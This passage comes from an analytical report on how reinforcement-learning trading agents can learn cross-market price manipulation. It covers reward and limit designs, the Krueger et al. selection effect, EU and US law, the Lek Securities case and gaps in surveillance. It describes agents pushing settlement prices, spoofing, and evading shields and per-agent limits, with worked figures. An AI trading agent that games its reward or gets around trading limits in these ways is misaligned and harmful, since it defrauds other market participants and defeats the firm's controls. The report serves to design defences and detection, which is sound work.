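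The two market makers spoofed less in total than when each traded alone. The simulation also ignores competition between their orders, which would reduce the benefit of following the other's spoof.

The same problem arises when the two agents trade for different companies in the same group. If the group books its share and option trades largely in separate companies, as Jane Street did with companies in India and Singapore, a penalty calculated separately for each company covers only one side of the trading.

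### Selection by the firm's total profit

If a firm chooses between agents by the firm's total profit, an agent could also come to push prices even when its own reward covers only one book and it shares no profit with other agents. This is an argument by analogy, and no trading experiment appears to have tested it.

Suppose a firm owns futures on 100,000 Arden shares and has two versions of a share-trading agent. One version happens to buy heavily before the close. It loses $52,000 each time, including charges, but the firm's futures gain $100,000. The other version breaks even and doesn't move the closing price. If the firm keeps the version that makes it more money overall, it keeps the one that raises the closing price. This can happen even if the agent's reward excludes the futures and nobody notices why they are gaining.

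*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrates a similar effect outside finance. In one test, an agent repeatedly plays a game against its own past choices. Cooperating lowers its reward in the current round but raises it in the next. The designers trained the agent to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should never cooperate.

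Ordinary learning methods mostly behaved as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Some learners began to cooperate, although the reward for each round had not changed. Agents that had cooperated earlier scored better later, so selection favoured giving up reward in the current round, even though the agents' own objective did not encourage it. Krueger and colleagues also found that agents using Q-learning, the method in Byrd's 2022 experiment, sometimes cooperated without this selection.

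Some evidence from trading suggests that selection by profit can produce manipulation, but only in one market. When Zhou and colleagues selected their institution's trading network by its final return alone, the average return was 51%, compared with 43% when they also gave a bonus for completing cycles. But that return came from the same stock that the institution traded, so one book's losses were not paying for another book's gains.

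Selection in a real firm would probably be weaker than in these experiments. An agent that keeps learning from its share-book profit will tend to stop making purchases that lose money, while the firm may review its agents only a few times a year. Random price changes also make the benefit harder to detect. If each version ran for 60 closes in separate periods, with the same $100,000 daily variation in the futures as before, the $48,000 difference would be about 2.6 standard errors. The firm could detect that only if a position of this size settled at every close, so firm-wide selection is a greater concern in a simulator.

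A firm can select for the same behaviour without replacing an agent. It could give more capital to the version that pushes the price, or let that version trade more often near the close.

### When a narrow reward is safe

The best argument for single-book rewards is that an agent whose reward includes no linked position only loses money on a push. The share agent would lose $52,000 on the Arden push and learn not to do it. This deterrent needs no detector, and the agent cannot get around it by disguising its orders.

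For an agent that is good at maximising its reward, this argument holds under three conditions:

- Its reward and every score that the firm uses to select, adjust or fund it leave out linked positions, or include too little of them to cover the cost of a push.
- It cannot raise its score by moving the price at which the firm values its own holdings.
- No round trip in its own book makes a profit by moving the price.

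Because the share agent pays trading charges, its reward can include a small part of the profit from outside its own book without giving it a reason to push the price. At two cents a share, the break-even position was futures on 2,000 Arden shares, so if the firm holds futures on 100,000, the reward can include up to 2% of the gain on those futures. At 5%, the agent's best push is 3,000 shares, which adds $45 to its reward and about $2,900 to the firm's profit. A bonus for firm-wide performance could therefore lead the agent to push a little, even if most of its reward comes from its own book.

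Designers can easily overlook the condition on the agent's own holdings. Suppose an agent owns 10,000 Arden shares at the end of a session, and its reward values them at the latest price. If it buys another 1,000 shares and raises that price by one cent, its original shares gain $100 on paper and the new ones are worth $5 more than it paid. The agent gains $105 in total and pays about $10 in charges, so its own inventory now acts as a linked position. Byrd's 2022 reward avoided this by counting only realised profits, but the 2025 reward used the value of the whole portfolio.

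If an agent can profit from a round trip in its own book, a narrow reward gives it a direct reason to move the price. Byrd's spoofing agent and the agent in Tsaknaki and colleagues' study both moved the price without holding an outside position. Anyone who holds a contract on the same price may gain or lose as a side effect.

Even when all three conditions hold, the agent may still move a benchmark. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit it. Suppose someone at the firm tells an execution agent to buy 100,000 shares in the last ten minutes of trading. The agent will try to buy them cheaply, but its buying will still raise the closing price. If that person also controls the firm's futures position, the firm has carried out a push even though the agent's reward gave it no reason to manipulate anything.

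A narrow reward also discourages some honest trading, such as hedging. A dealer who has sold calls on 10,000 Arden shares, with a delta of 0.5, can hedge by owning 5,000 shares. If the price falls by $1, the dealer loses $5,000 on the shares and gains about $5,000 on the calls. An agent rewarded only for its share profit would be penalized for the loss without being credited for the gain, so it would have no reason to hedge.

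## Rewards and limits that cover all linked positions

An agent whose reward leaves out linked positions has no reason to push a price to benefit them, but it also has no reason to hedge them. A designer can give the agent a hedging target, deduct from its reward any gains that its own trading brings to linked positions, or limit what it may trade near a settlement.

### A narrow reward with a hedging target

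The designer can make hedging part of the task for the dealer who has sold calls on 10,000 Arden shares. A separate risk system calculates how many shares the dealer should own, and the agent loses reward when the dealer's holding differs from that number. The reward excludes the options' gains and losses.

If the target depends on the current price, though, the reward can again depend on the linked position. Suppose the calls are about to expire, their strike is $100 and Arden trades at $100.01. The target is now 10,000 shares, but the agent owns none. Buying them would cost about $700 in charges and price impact. Selling 1,500 shares short would cost about $41 and lower the price to $99.995. At that price the calls expire worthless and the target drops to zero, so the agent is only 1,500 shares away from it. Unless the reward heavily penalizes that remaining gap, the agent does better by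 pushing the price below the strike. This also saves the firm from paying out on the calls, even though the reward doesn't include option profit. Calculating the target from a price that excludes the agent's impact would remove this incentive.

A narrow reward also needs a matching rule for choosing between agents, because choosing by the firm's total profit could restore the incentive to push prices. Of the two share agents described earlier, the one that pushed the closing price lost $52,000 on shares but added $100,000 to the firm's futures profit. If the firm subtracts that $100,000 before comparing the agents, the one that pushed the price scores −$52,000 and the other scores zero. The firm can still count the rest of its futures profit.

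### Charging for gains the agent caused

The same subtraction can go into the agent's reward. The following charge is an illustration, not a published or tested method:

reward from a push = λQq − cλq² − β × max(0, λQq)

Here β is the share of the linked gain that the charge takes back, whereas earlier it was the fraction of a price rise that carries over to another market. If a trade moves the price against the linked position, λQq is negative and the charge is zero.

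With β = 1, the gain and the charge cancel, which leaves −cλq², so every push loses money. The reward still includes profits and losses from price moves the agent did not cause. If good news raises Arden's share price by $1, futures on 100,000 shares add $100,000 to the reward, and if bad news lowers it by $1, they subtract the same amount. The agent therefore has a reason to hedge.

The charge depends on an estimate of λ. If the designer estimates λ at half its true value and sets β = 1, the agent's best push in the Arden example is 50,000 shares. The futures gain $50,000, the shares lose $12,500 and the charge is $25,000, so the agent's reward is $12,500, a quarter of the original profit.

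But the charge exists only in the reward calculation. The firm pays nobody that $25,000, so it makes $37,500, or three-quarters of the original profit. A designer who watched only the reward would overestimate how well the charge was working:

| Estimated λ as a share of its true value | Shares bought | Rise in settlement price | Agent's reward | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 100,000 | $1.00 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
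| 50% | 50,000 | $0.50 | $12,500 | $37,500 |
| 75% | 25,000 | $0.25 | $3,125 | $21,875 |
| 90% | 10,000 | $0.10 | $500 | $9,500 |
| 100% | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

These figures leave out trading charges. A charge of two cents a share would stop the remaining push only if the estimate of λ were less than 2% too low. For futures on 10,000 shares, the same charge would stop it if the estimate were up to 20% too low.

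The agent will also tend to find the moments when the estimate is worst. Suppose the designer's λ is correct on average, but in a quiet hour each share moves the price twice as far. If a contract can settle in that hour, a push of 50,000 shares earns the agent $25,000 and the firm $75,000, which is more than the firm could make in an ordinary hour with no charge. Phillips chose a quiet hour for his rand trades. Setting β at 2 would cover this case, but it would also charge honest trades twice their effect in ordinary hours.

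In a simulator, the designer can measure the gain directly by running the same session twice, with and without the agent's trades, and comparing the value of the linked positions. Aubert and colleagues make this kind of comparison in the proof of their bound, holding all other traders' orders fixed. But their general model allows the market maker's purchases to trigger further purchases by others. If those followers increase a price rise by half, a comparison that holds their orders fixed measures only two-thirds of the gain. The run without the agent's trades should therefore let the other traders respond.

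The market maker in that paper is also the closest published comparison for these designs, since it trades an option and its underlying asset under one reward. That reward includes the option payoff. The market maker is penalized for departing from the delta hedge, at a yearly rate of four times the square of the gap in shares. In the experiments, a hard limit stops it from holding more shares, long or short, than its options cover.

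The penalty discourages the market maker from holding any net exposure that could gain from a push, but neither measure penalizes moving the price itself. Leaving 50 calls that are certain to pay out unhedged for a tenth of a trading day reduces the reward by $3.97, which is more than the $2.88 that the earlier push with 50 calls would earn. Leaving them unhedged for a minute reduces it by only about 10 cents. The penalty therefore restrains the market maker in the experiments, which trades ten times a day, far better than it would restrain an agent that could drop its hedge just before the close.

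### Limits near settlement

The designer needs an estimate of λ to set the level of a hard limit, but the limit can be enforced without one while the agent is trading. Suppose a shield blocks an agent's market orders for Arden shares in the last half-hour whenever the firm's exposure to the closing price exceeds 20,000 shares. The trader with futures on 100,000 shares can no longer push the price in that half-hour. A trader with futures on exactly 20,000 shares still can, and makes up to $1,620 after trading charges. Lowering the limit to 2,000 shares would remove that profit, because charges use up the whole gain at that size.

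The agent can get around the limit by buying shortly before the half-hour begins. If 60% of the price rise lasts until the close, the trader with futures on 100,000 shares can still make $18,000 before charges. A longer window would reduce this profit but block more honest trading. The shield should also cover waiting orders where these can set the price. DRW's bids raised a settlement price without any trade, so a limit on market orders would not have applied to them.

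The same shield can stop a dealer from hedging. Suppose a dealer has sold calls on 50,000 shares with a delta of 0.5 and owns 25,000 shares. Good news 15 minutes before the close raises the delta to 0.9, so the dealer needs another 20,000 shares. If the shield counts only the options, their exposure is over the limit and the shield blocks the dealer from sending a market order. If Arden then rises by another $1, not having those shares costs the dealer about $20,000.

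Buying those shares would have raised the closing price and increased what the dealer owed on the calls. A shield that blocks only trades that move the price in the linked position's favor would therefore have let the dealer buy. It would still stop the trader who owns futures from buying to push the price up.

A cap on firm-wide delta limits positions instead of trades. A cap of 20,000 shares would prevent a trader from holding an unhedged position in futures on 100,000 Arden shares. But adding up deltas can hide an incentive to move the price. Suppose a firm has bought futures on 100,000 shares that settle today and sold futures on 100,000 shares that settle next month. Its total delta is about zero, so the cap permits both positions. If the firm pushes today's close up by $1, it gains $100,000 on the expiring futures. Its short position in next month's futures loses value, but recovers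 when the share price falls back. The firm can still make the original $50,000.

Grouping positions by the price and time at which they settle would expose this. It would also avoid the opposite error of flagging a fund that owns 500,000 Arden shares and no derivatives. That fund is far above a 20,000-share cap on delta, but it holds no contract that pays on today's close.

### When delta is the wrong measure

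Threshold contracts can have almost no delta just before a push in the share price makes them pay. Suppose a trader holds 100,000 contracts that each pay $1 if Arden closes at or above a threshold. The share price is 10 cents below it, and so little time remains that further price moves have a standard deviation of 2.5 cents. If those moves are normally distributed, the contracts' combined delta is about 535 shares.

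That is well within both 20,000-share limits. But buying 10,000 shares would close the gap at a cost of $500 and give the contracts an even chance of paying $100,000, which makes them worth about $50,000. A charge calculated from delta would be about $54 (535 shares times 10 cents).

Once the price reaches the threshold, the delta of the same contracts jumps to about 1.6 million shares. An honest trader who bought them long before and has not traded since would then be far over the cap. The cap would also miss the manipulator, because the delta is still too low when the manipulator sends the order.

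The designer can instead recalculate the value of every linked position at the price that the agent's trade would produce. If V(P) is the total value of those positions at price P, then:

linked gain = V(P + λq) − V(P)

For futures, the charge is still λQq, so nothing changes. For the threshold contracts, it is about $50,000, which makes the push unprofitable on average.

A limit can use the same calculation. Moving the price by x dollars costs cx²/λ, or $50,000 × x² for Arden with c = 1/2. The shield applies if some realistic x would add more to the value of the linked positions than the move costs. A 10-cent move costs $500 and adds about $50,000 to the value of the threshold contracts. For futures on 100,000 shares, the gain exceeds the cost for any rise of less than $2.

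### Missing positions and divided trades

A charge can take back only the gains on positions the designer has included in it. Suppose a firm has futures on 100,000 Arden shares and similar contracts on another 50,000 shares at a prediction market. The agent's reward includes profits from both, but the charge covers only the futures. With β = 1 and the correct λ, the agent still buys 50,000 shares to raise the value of the prediction-market contracts and earns a reward of $12,500. The firm makes $62,500 because the futures also gain.

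This error is easy to make if one team calculates profit and another maintains the list of linked positions. A safer rule is to use the same list for both, so that profit from a venue counts toward the reward only once the charge covers that venue. The reward then excludes profit from any market the designer has missed. The agent may lose the benefit of an honest hedge there, but it also has no reason to manipulate prices to profit in that market.

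The charge needs a further change for dark pools, because the linked position is a waiting order and the agent can move the price without trading. In the earlier example, a visible sell order for 100 shares lowered the midpoint by four cents and saved the buyer $2,000. Nobody filled that order, so a formula that multiplies λ by the number of shares traded gives a charge of zero. The calculation has to use the change in the midpoint and the number of shares that the agent's hidden orders then trade.

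When several agents work for one firm, the designer should use the firm's total linked position to calculate the charge on each agent's trades. Suppose one agent holds the futures and another buys the shares, and both learn from their combined profit. If the charge counts only the share agent's own linked positions, Q is zero and so is the charge. If it counts the firm's 100,000, the charge is the same as if one agent had made all the trades. Splitting the purchase between ten share agents doesn't change the total charge, because each agent's charge is proportional to the shares it buys.

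Separate limits for each agent are easier to avoid than one limit on their combined position. With a 20,000-share limit, five agents could each hold futures on 20,000 shares and still trade in the last half-hour. If they learn from their combined profit, together they have the same incentive as one agent holding futures on 100,000 shares.

Adding up charges can also penalise trades that cancel out. If one agent buys 10,000 shares while another sells 10,000, the firm has not moved the price overall, but the buyer still incurs the charge if the firm owns futures. To avoid this, the designer can calculate the charge on the firm's net trading and divide it between the agents. These measures do not cover a partner at another firm, whose positions only a regulator or an exchange may be able to see.

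### Honest hedging can change the payoff

A dealer who buys shares to hedge an option also moves the share price that determines the option's payoff. Itkin and Sánchez-Betancourt (2026), in *When Hedging Changes the Payoff*, worked out how the dealer can still hedge exactly. In their model the payoff is fixed at expiry, and the dealer sells its shares just afterwards, before paying the option holder.

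In the simplest version, the share price has only two possible final values. The dealer chooses its holding to satisfy:

shares held = difference between the two payoffs / difference between the two prices

The payoffs depend on the shares held, because the dealer's purchases raise both final prices. The dealer therefore has to solve for the two together. For calls on N shares with strike K, and possible prices Sᵤ and S_d before the dealer's impact, the solution in the ordinary case is:

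shares held = N(Sᵤ − K) / (Sᵤ − S_d − λN)

Suppose Arden trades at $100 and will end at $101 or $99, and a dealer has sold calls on 10,000 shares with a strike of $100. Without price impact, the dealer would hedge by holding 5,000 shares. With price impact, the dealer needs 5,263. Buying those shares raises the higher final price by 5.3 cents, so the calls would pay $10,526 at that price instead of $10,000. If interest is zero and the dealer's average trade price includes half of its price impact, the hedge costs $5,263 instead of $5,000. With calls on 100,000 shares, the dealer needs 100,000 shares, and the hedge costs $100,000 instead of the $50,000 it would cost without price impact.

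The dealer's purchases raise what it owes. Itkin and Sánchez-Betancourt prove a general version of this for markets where traders cannot expect to profit from a round trip in the asset itself. If a payoff only rises or only falls as the price rises, an exact hedge costs at least as much as it would without price impact.

In 9 of 1,000 simulated price paths, the dealer's hedging caused calls to pay out that would otherwise have expired worthless. A rule against any trade that changes a payoff would treat this hedging as manipulation, although it cost the dealer money. The dealer would owe nothing under the charge on linked gains, and a limit that blocks only favourable trades would not apply.

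Threshold contracts are harder to hedge. Suppose a dealer has sold 10,000 contracts that each pay $1 if Arden ends at or above $99.03, and the price will again be $101 or $99. The usual hedge is to buy 5,000 shares. Buying them raises the lower price to $99.05, so the contracts pay in both cases and the dealer needs no hedge. If the dealer sells the shares, the lower price returns to $99, the contracts pay in only one case, and the dealer needs the hedge again. Itkin and Sánchez-Betancourt show that no exact hedge exists when the threshold falls between the lower price without the hedge and the lower price with it. An agent following a simple hedging target could keep buying and selling without ever reaching it.

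The model also shows why a simulator can pass a common test for price manipulation and still reward an agent for pushing up the share price. If interest is zero and trading costs are at the lowest level that passes the test, buying shares and selling them again breaks even. An agent that also owns calls certain to pay out can buy shares to raise the price, collect a higher payoff at expiry, and then sell the shares at no loss. A larger push always earns more, so testing the shares alone is not enough.

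### Closing a hedge

When a dealer reduces a hedge, the trade moves the price in the dealer's favour. A dealer who has sold calls holds shares to hedge them, and selling those shares lowers the share price, which reduces what the dealer owes on the calls.

Suppose the dealer has sold calls on 10,000 Arden shares that are certain to pay out, and owns 10,000 shares. If it sells all its shares in the closing auction and the settlement price falls by 10 cents, the dealer saves $1,000 on the calls but receives $1,000 less for the shares, so it gains nothing overall. The charge on linked gains still takes $1,000 from the agent's reward, and a directional limit might block the sale.

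Either would encourage the agent to keep the shares until after the close. The calls would have settled by then, so the dealer would lose money on the shares if their price fell before it could sell them. A $1 drop would cost it $10,000.

The designer can safely exempt the sale, up to the size of the hedge, only if the dealer sells at the settlement price. If the dealer instead sells gradually in the last few minutes and the calls settle on the final price, the shares sell for an average of 5 cents less while the calls pay 10 cents less, so the dealer gains $500 from closing a genuine hedge. For a contract that settles on an average price, selling evenly throughout the averaging period would come close to the auction case.

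A manipulator could exploit an exemption for hedges by calling an ordinary share holding a hedge after the fact, or by selling half of a real hedge in the auction and the rest once the price has recovered. In the Arden example, the second method would make about $250. The firm can deal with the first method by recording each hedge when the agent opens it. To deal with the second, it must apply the charge if the agent sells only part of the hedge in the auction.

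The effect of selling the shares before expiry also depends on how much of the price impact from buying them remains. When the dealer bought its 10,000 shares, it raised the price by 10 cents. If that rise lasted, the sale only returns the price to where it would have been without the dealer. If it faded, the sale pushes the price 10 cents below that level. In the simulations by Aubert and colleagues, 30% of a trade's impact is permanent. If the other 70% of the rise had faded by expiry, the sale would leave the price 7 cents below that level and save the dealer $700 on the calls.

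In earlier work by Bouchard, Loeper and Zou, a dealer closes a cash-settled hedge before the payoff is fixed, so with constant impact and volatility, its effect on the price cancels out by expiry. Itkin and Sánchez-Betancourt contrast this with their own model, in which the dealer's hedging leaves the settlement price changed. Both dealers are hedging honestly, but a charge on each trade separately misses the difference between them. A charge based on the gap between the final settlement price and the price if the agent had never traded would capture that difference, and would not penalize the dealer for removing its own earlier impact.

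This comparison would make the charge fairer, but it needs a good model of how price impact fades over the whole life of the hedge. Such a model is easier to build in a simulator than in a live market. A firm trading live might do better with the auction exemption and a limit on other favourable trades near settlement.

Limits that interfere with hedging would probably make options more expensive for customers, especially where contracts expire often. According to Itkin and Sánchez-Betancourt, options expiring the same day made up 59% of S&P 500 index option volume in 2025. They calibrate their two-price model to calls on SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, one day before expiry. The model accounts for 85% of the typical gap between buying and selling prices for calls with strikes within 0.5% of the fund's price, but only 4.5% across all strikes.

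The calibration infers price impact from the fund's spread and the number of shares on offer, without measuring how far trades moved the price, so it is weak evidence that hedging changes payoffs in a market this large. The close fit for options near the strike does suggest that dealers pass hedging costs on to customers. Dealers may have to trade most in the last minutes to hedge these options.

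## Laws and surveillance that cover several markets

Both the European Union and the United States prohibit trading in one market to distort a price in another. These laws are broader than a firm's own limits, which are voluntary and cover only that firm's positions. To enforce the prohibition, a regulator often has to prove why somebody traded, and it needs records from both markets.

### The European indicators

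The EU's Market Abuse Regulation (*Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2014) defines manipulation largely by its effect. Under Article 12, an order, trade or other behaviour counts as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or if it secures an abnormal or artificial price.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) lists practices that can meet this definition. One is "inter-trading venues manipulation", which means trading or placing orders in one place to improperly influence the price of the same instrument in another. Another is "cross-product manipulation", in which the trader acts "with a view to improperly influencing the price of a related financial instrument". Both include trades made outside any venue.

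The Commission adds indicators that can help to identify these practices, and several of them describe manipulations covered earlier:

| Indicator in the EU list | Example |
|---|---|
| Trades or orders that raise, lower or hold a price in the days before a related derivative expires | Buying Arden shares before the futures settle |
| Trades that carry a price past a strike or barrier, or keep it from getting there | Closing a 10-cent gap so that threshold contracts pay |
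| Trades that change a settlement price used as a reference, for instance for margin | Pushing a future's daily settlement price |
| Trades that change the best bid or offer when another trade's price depends on the spread | Moving the midpoint that a dark pool uses |

The indicator in the last row refers to a completed trade, but the 100-share sell order in the dark-pool example never traded. This makes little difference, because the definition of manipulation between venues includes placing orders. The Commission also lists pinging as a separate practice.

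A match with an indicator is a reason to investigate but does not prove manipulation. For example, the arbitrageur who sells Arden shares at the close on expiry day may also match the first row.

### SEC v. Lek Securities

In March 2017 the SEC sued the New York broker Lek Securities, its chief executive Samuel Lek, the foreign day-trading firm Avalon, and the two men it said controlled Avalon, Nathan Fayyer and Sergey Pustelnik. The SEC alleged that Avalon had traded stocks at a loss to move the prices of options on them. It counted more than 600 instances between August 2012 and December 2015, with profits of over $7 million. It also alleged a larger scheme of layering, a form of spoofing that uses orders at several prices.

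The complaint describes Avalon's trading in the shoe company Deckers on 3 October 2014. In under nine minutes, Avalon bought 32,549 shares, about 70% of all trading in the stock, and the midpoint between the bid and ask prices rose from $94.36 to $95.135. The rise made puts cheaper, and Avalon bought 951 contracts, which covered 95,100 shares. The stock then began to fall, partly because, according to the SEC, the dealers who had sold the puts hedged by selling shares. Avalon sold its shares as the price fell further, to $93.98, and then sold the puts. It lost $29,707 on the stock and made $54,640 on the options, for a net profit of $24,933.

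These are the same steps as the loop through Arden's shares and futures, with purchased puts in place of sold futures. Avalon lost about 91 cents a share on the stock, more than the 78 cents the price had risen. That gives a c of about 1.2 in the push formula, which is a high cost. The trade still made money because the puts covered almost three times as many shares as Avalon had bought.

Lek Securities and Samuel Lek asked the court to dismiss the case. They argued that Avalon's orders could not send a false signal because the orders were real and could be filled, and that Avalon's stock trades hedged its options. Judge Denise Cote (2017) refused in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Lek Securities Corporation et al*, rejecting the idea that an order in the open market can never be manipulative.

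The two defendants later asked for judgment without a trial, describing the stock trades as hedging and "price discovery". In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Lek Securities Corporation et al*, Cote (2019) refused again because they had offered no real evidence of such a strategy. No expert had defined the strategy, explained how to recognise it in trading records and identified the trades that followed it, and no trader had explained it. She contrasted this with the DRW case over swap futures, where the defendants had offered evidence of a legitimate economic reason for their trading.

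Lek Securities and its chief executive settled before trial. In November 2019 a jury found Avalon, Fayyer and Pustelnik liable, and the SEC put the profits from the two schemes at more than $25 million. The SEC (2022) reported that an appeals court had upheld the judgment, which imposed a penalty of $7.5 million on each of the three. The final judgment did not separately order them to give up their profits, so the payments it ordered totaled $22.5 million, less than the schemes had earned.

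FINRA and a dozen exchanges also fined Lek Securities $900,000 and barred Samuel Lek from the industry for life, according to FinanceFeeds' *FINRA and major Exchanges fine Lek Securities*.

### Whether real trades alone can be manipulative

Avalon actually bought and sold Deckers shares, whereas a spoofer cancels its orders. US courts disagree about whether real trades are manipulative just because the trader made them to move a price.

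In *SEC v. Vali Mgmt. Partners* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit took the broader view. It repeated its earlier position that ordinary open-market trades can be manipulation when the trader has manipulative intent, and that intent is sometimes the only difference between legal and illegal trading. The ruling does not set a precedent, but it relies on earlier decisions that do.

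The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, took a narrower view in *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt* (2001). A lender held notes that it could exchange for shares at a discount to the market price, so a lower price would give it more shares. The borrower accused it of selling the shares short to push the price down. The court held that short sales, even in large volumes, were not manipulative by themselves. The borrower also had to show that the lender had done something to put false information into the market. Under this ruling, a linked position that gives a trader a motive to move the price is not enough to prove manipulation.

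The two views may be closer in practice than they sound. In the Avalon trial, Cote told the jury that to find the defendants liable, it had to find that they had the required intent and that they sent a false pricing signal or created a false impression of supply and demand. The defendants wanted the jury to be required to find an artificial effect on the market too, but the Second Circuit said its decisions do not require one.

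It is still disputed whether buying a stock for an outside purpose is itself a false signal. Other traders may take a large purchase as a sign that the buyer thinks the stock is worth more, so a buyer who only wants to move an option price misleads them. But index funds and hedgers also buy for reasons unrelated to a stock's value, and nobody accuses them of deception. A better distinction is how a trader buys. An index fund tries to keep its price impact low, whereas a manipulator benefits from it. Evidence that a trader passed up cheaper ways of buying the same shares could be the "something more" that the Third Circuit wanted.

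### Intent when a strategy is learned

American lawyers call the required state of mind scienter. In her 2017 ruling, Cote set out how it differs between the provisions that the SEC used:

| Rule | State of mind the SEC must prove |
|---|---|
| Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, with Rule 10b-5 | Intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, or recklessness |
| Section 9(a)(2) of the same Act | Wilfulness and a manipulative motive, with the purpose of inducing others to trade |
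| Section 17(a)(1) of the Securities Act | Scienter |
| Section 17(a)(3) of the same Act | None |

Recklessness here means an extreme departure from ordinary care. Negligence is not enough under section 10(b).

None of these rulings concerned a learning agent. A court would probably look at the people who designed the agent, ran it or kept it running, and Cote notes that courts can infer intent from circumstances. Suppose a firm's designers included futures profits in the reward of an agent that traded shares, found in simulation that the agent bought shares at a loss before each close, and then let it trade live. Those facts would be strong evidence against the firm. The case would be harder to prove if the designers had tested only the agent's profit and nobody had noticed the pattern. The SEC would then have to argue that failing to check was reckless, and firms have few established standards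 for what to check.

The case against a firm is easier to make if the firm was warned. According to the SEC's complaint, FINRA told Lek Securities within a week that Avalon's stock and option trades looked manipulative, and Lek reviewed the trades and let them continue. A firm that ignored such a warning could hardly defend itself by saying that its agent had found the strategy on its own.

Section 17(a)(3) requires no scienter, which helps most when the trades themselves mislead, as layered orders do. But if only intent distinguishes a manipulative purchase from an ordinary one, a court that finds no intent may have no manipulation to punish.

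Article 12 of the EU regulation avoids some of this difficulty because its definition covers behaviour that is likely to mislead, so a push that nobody planned could qualify. But the EU descriptions of cross-market practices use the phrase "with a view to", and a firm could argue that its agent had no such aim. In reply, a regulator could rely on Article 12 and on the indicators, most of which refer to effects. It would still have to show that the signal was misleading or the price artificial, which requires a good estimate of what the price would have been otherwise.

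A learned strategy may also leave the firm with little evidence for its defence. Cote expected somebody to define Avalon's supposed strategy and match it to Avalon's trades, and a firm may have nobody who can do that for a neural network. But an investigator can rerun a program, which is impossible with a human trader. If the futures position is one of the agent's inputs, the investigator can set it to zero and see whether the agent still buys Arden shares before the close. If the position affected only the reward during training, the investigator would have to retrain the agent without it. This makes Zhang's proposed test practical, though an honest arbitrageur's agent would also change its behaviour.

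### Who can connect the trades

A firm that keeps its records together can match its own trades in any two markets, but a broker can match only the orders that pass through it. Avalon mostly traded stocks and options through one account at Lek Securities, and the SEC alleged that Samuel Lek watched both kinds of trade on the broker's system. In 2013 the traders moved the scheme to another broker, then moved it back after that broker objected. Wang and Cerisano allegedly kept their opposite orders at separate brokers, so neither broker alone could connect them.

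Lek Securities' automated control, Q6, worked like a single-book penalty. It blocked a trader who traded on both sides of the market but placed far more orders on one side. The limit was initially a difference of 10 orders, but the broker raised it to 100 for Avalon's account within about a week. Even at 10, the control did not compare stock trades with option positions.

An exchange has a full record of its own order books but little information about orders elsewhere. In July 2013 the exchange operator BATS told the broker Lek Securities that it had found 1,700 instances of layering by Avalon in two days. Lek responded by sending Avalon's orders to other exchanges.

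FINRA can look across exchanges, and it took about a week to find the pattern in Avalon's trading, which shows that it could connect stock trades with option trades in 2012. It repeated its concerns over the next six months and met the broker in January 2013. In May 2014 it settled a similar case with another firm, HAP Trading, on behalf of several exchanges. It included this kind of trading in its published priorities every year from 2013 until the lawsuit. Yet the alleged scheme ran until December 2015, and the SEC sued more than four and a half years after FINRA's first warning.

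India's authorities also had records of both sides of Jane Street's trading, and their reviews reportedly reached different conclusions. In other cases, such as Polymarket's Bitcoin contracts and Bitcoin trading on Binance, there may be no single authority with records of both.

### The US audit trail and its gap for futures

The most complete US trading record is the Consolidated Audit Trail. SIFMA's *Concept Release on CAT and Other Audit Trails and Data Sources* (2026), a letter from the securities industry's trade group, describes it as the market-wide audit trail for shares and listed options. That description covers both the shares and the options in a scheme like Avalon's.

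The audit trail does not cover futures. If somebody pushed up Arden's closing price to gain on futures, the trail would include the purchase of the 100,000 shares but not the futures contracts that made it profitable. An investigator would have to get the futures records separately and establish that the same person made both sets of trades. That is feasible once someone suspects a push, but it is a poor way to find a manipulative purchase among thousands of large purchases near the close.

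The trail's future is uncertain. The SEC approved the plan for it in 2016, and regulators have since retired older systems, including the Order Audit Trail System (SEC, 2026). The SEC opened a broad review of the trail on 16 April 2026. *The CAT's Ninth Life*, a summary by the law firm Katten, reports that annual costs have grown from an estimated $55.8 million to over $248 million, and that the SEC asked whether to abolish the trail.

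Roland (2026) reported in *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* on 11 August 2026 that SEC chair Paul Atkins planned to restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail, change its funding and rescind the 2012 rule that created it. Because the debate is focused on cost, regulators seem unlikely to add futures to it soon. A replacement could make stock and option trades harder to connect if it no longer identified the same customer in both.

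### Sharing order data in the EU

In the EU, national authorities supervise the venues, so the gap in surveillance lies between countries. According to a Council of the EU paper, the authority responsible for an instrument could not monitor its order books when it traded in another member state. The EU Listing Act responded by adding Article 25a to the Market Abuse Regulation. The article (Better Regulation, *Article 25a Mechanism to exchange order data*, 2024) required authorities that supervise venues with significant cross-border activity to set up an ongoing exchange of order data by 5 June 2026. They can delegate the work to ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority.

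ESMA advised the European Commission in May 2025 on how to identify those venues, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA Final Report on the Listing Act Technical Advice* (2025). The Commission still had to adopt the detailed rules. The June deadline has passed, but it is unclear whether authorities are exchanging the data.

Such an exchange would be most useful against spoofing between venues, where the misleading order and the real one are minutes or seconds apart. It would be less useful against a settlement push, because a trader can buy cash-settled contracts weeks in advance and then place no further orders in them. The order data from the afternoon of the push would then show only the share purchases.

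Transaction reports could help to fill that gap, but firms file them under three separate regimes, one for trades in financial instruments, one for derivatives, and one for securities lending and similar deals. ESMA's *Final Report On RTS 22 on transaction data reporting* (2025) concluded that these regimes were burdensome enough to need a full review instead of isolated changes. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026), published in July, proposes interim simplifications while work begins on a longer-term design. The aim is to simplify reporting, but better-connected reports would also make linked positions easier to find.

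### A detection model for Bank Nifty options

*Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (Chen and Hybinette, 2026) tests whether public prices alone can reveal cross-market manipulation. It uses minute-by-minute data on Bank Nifty options and takes its examples from the days that SEBI identified in its order against Jane Street.

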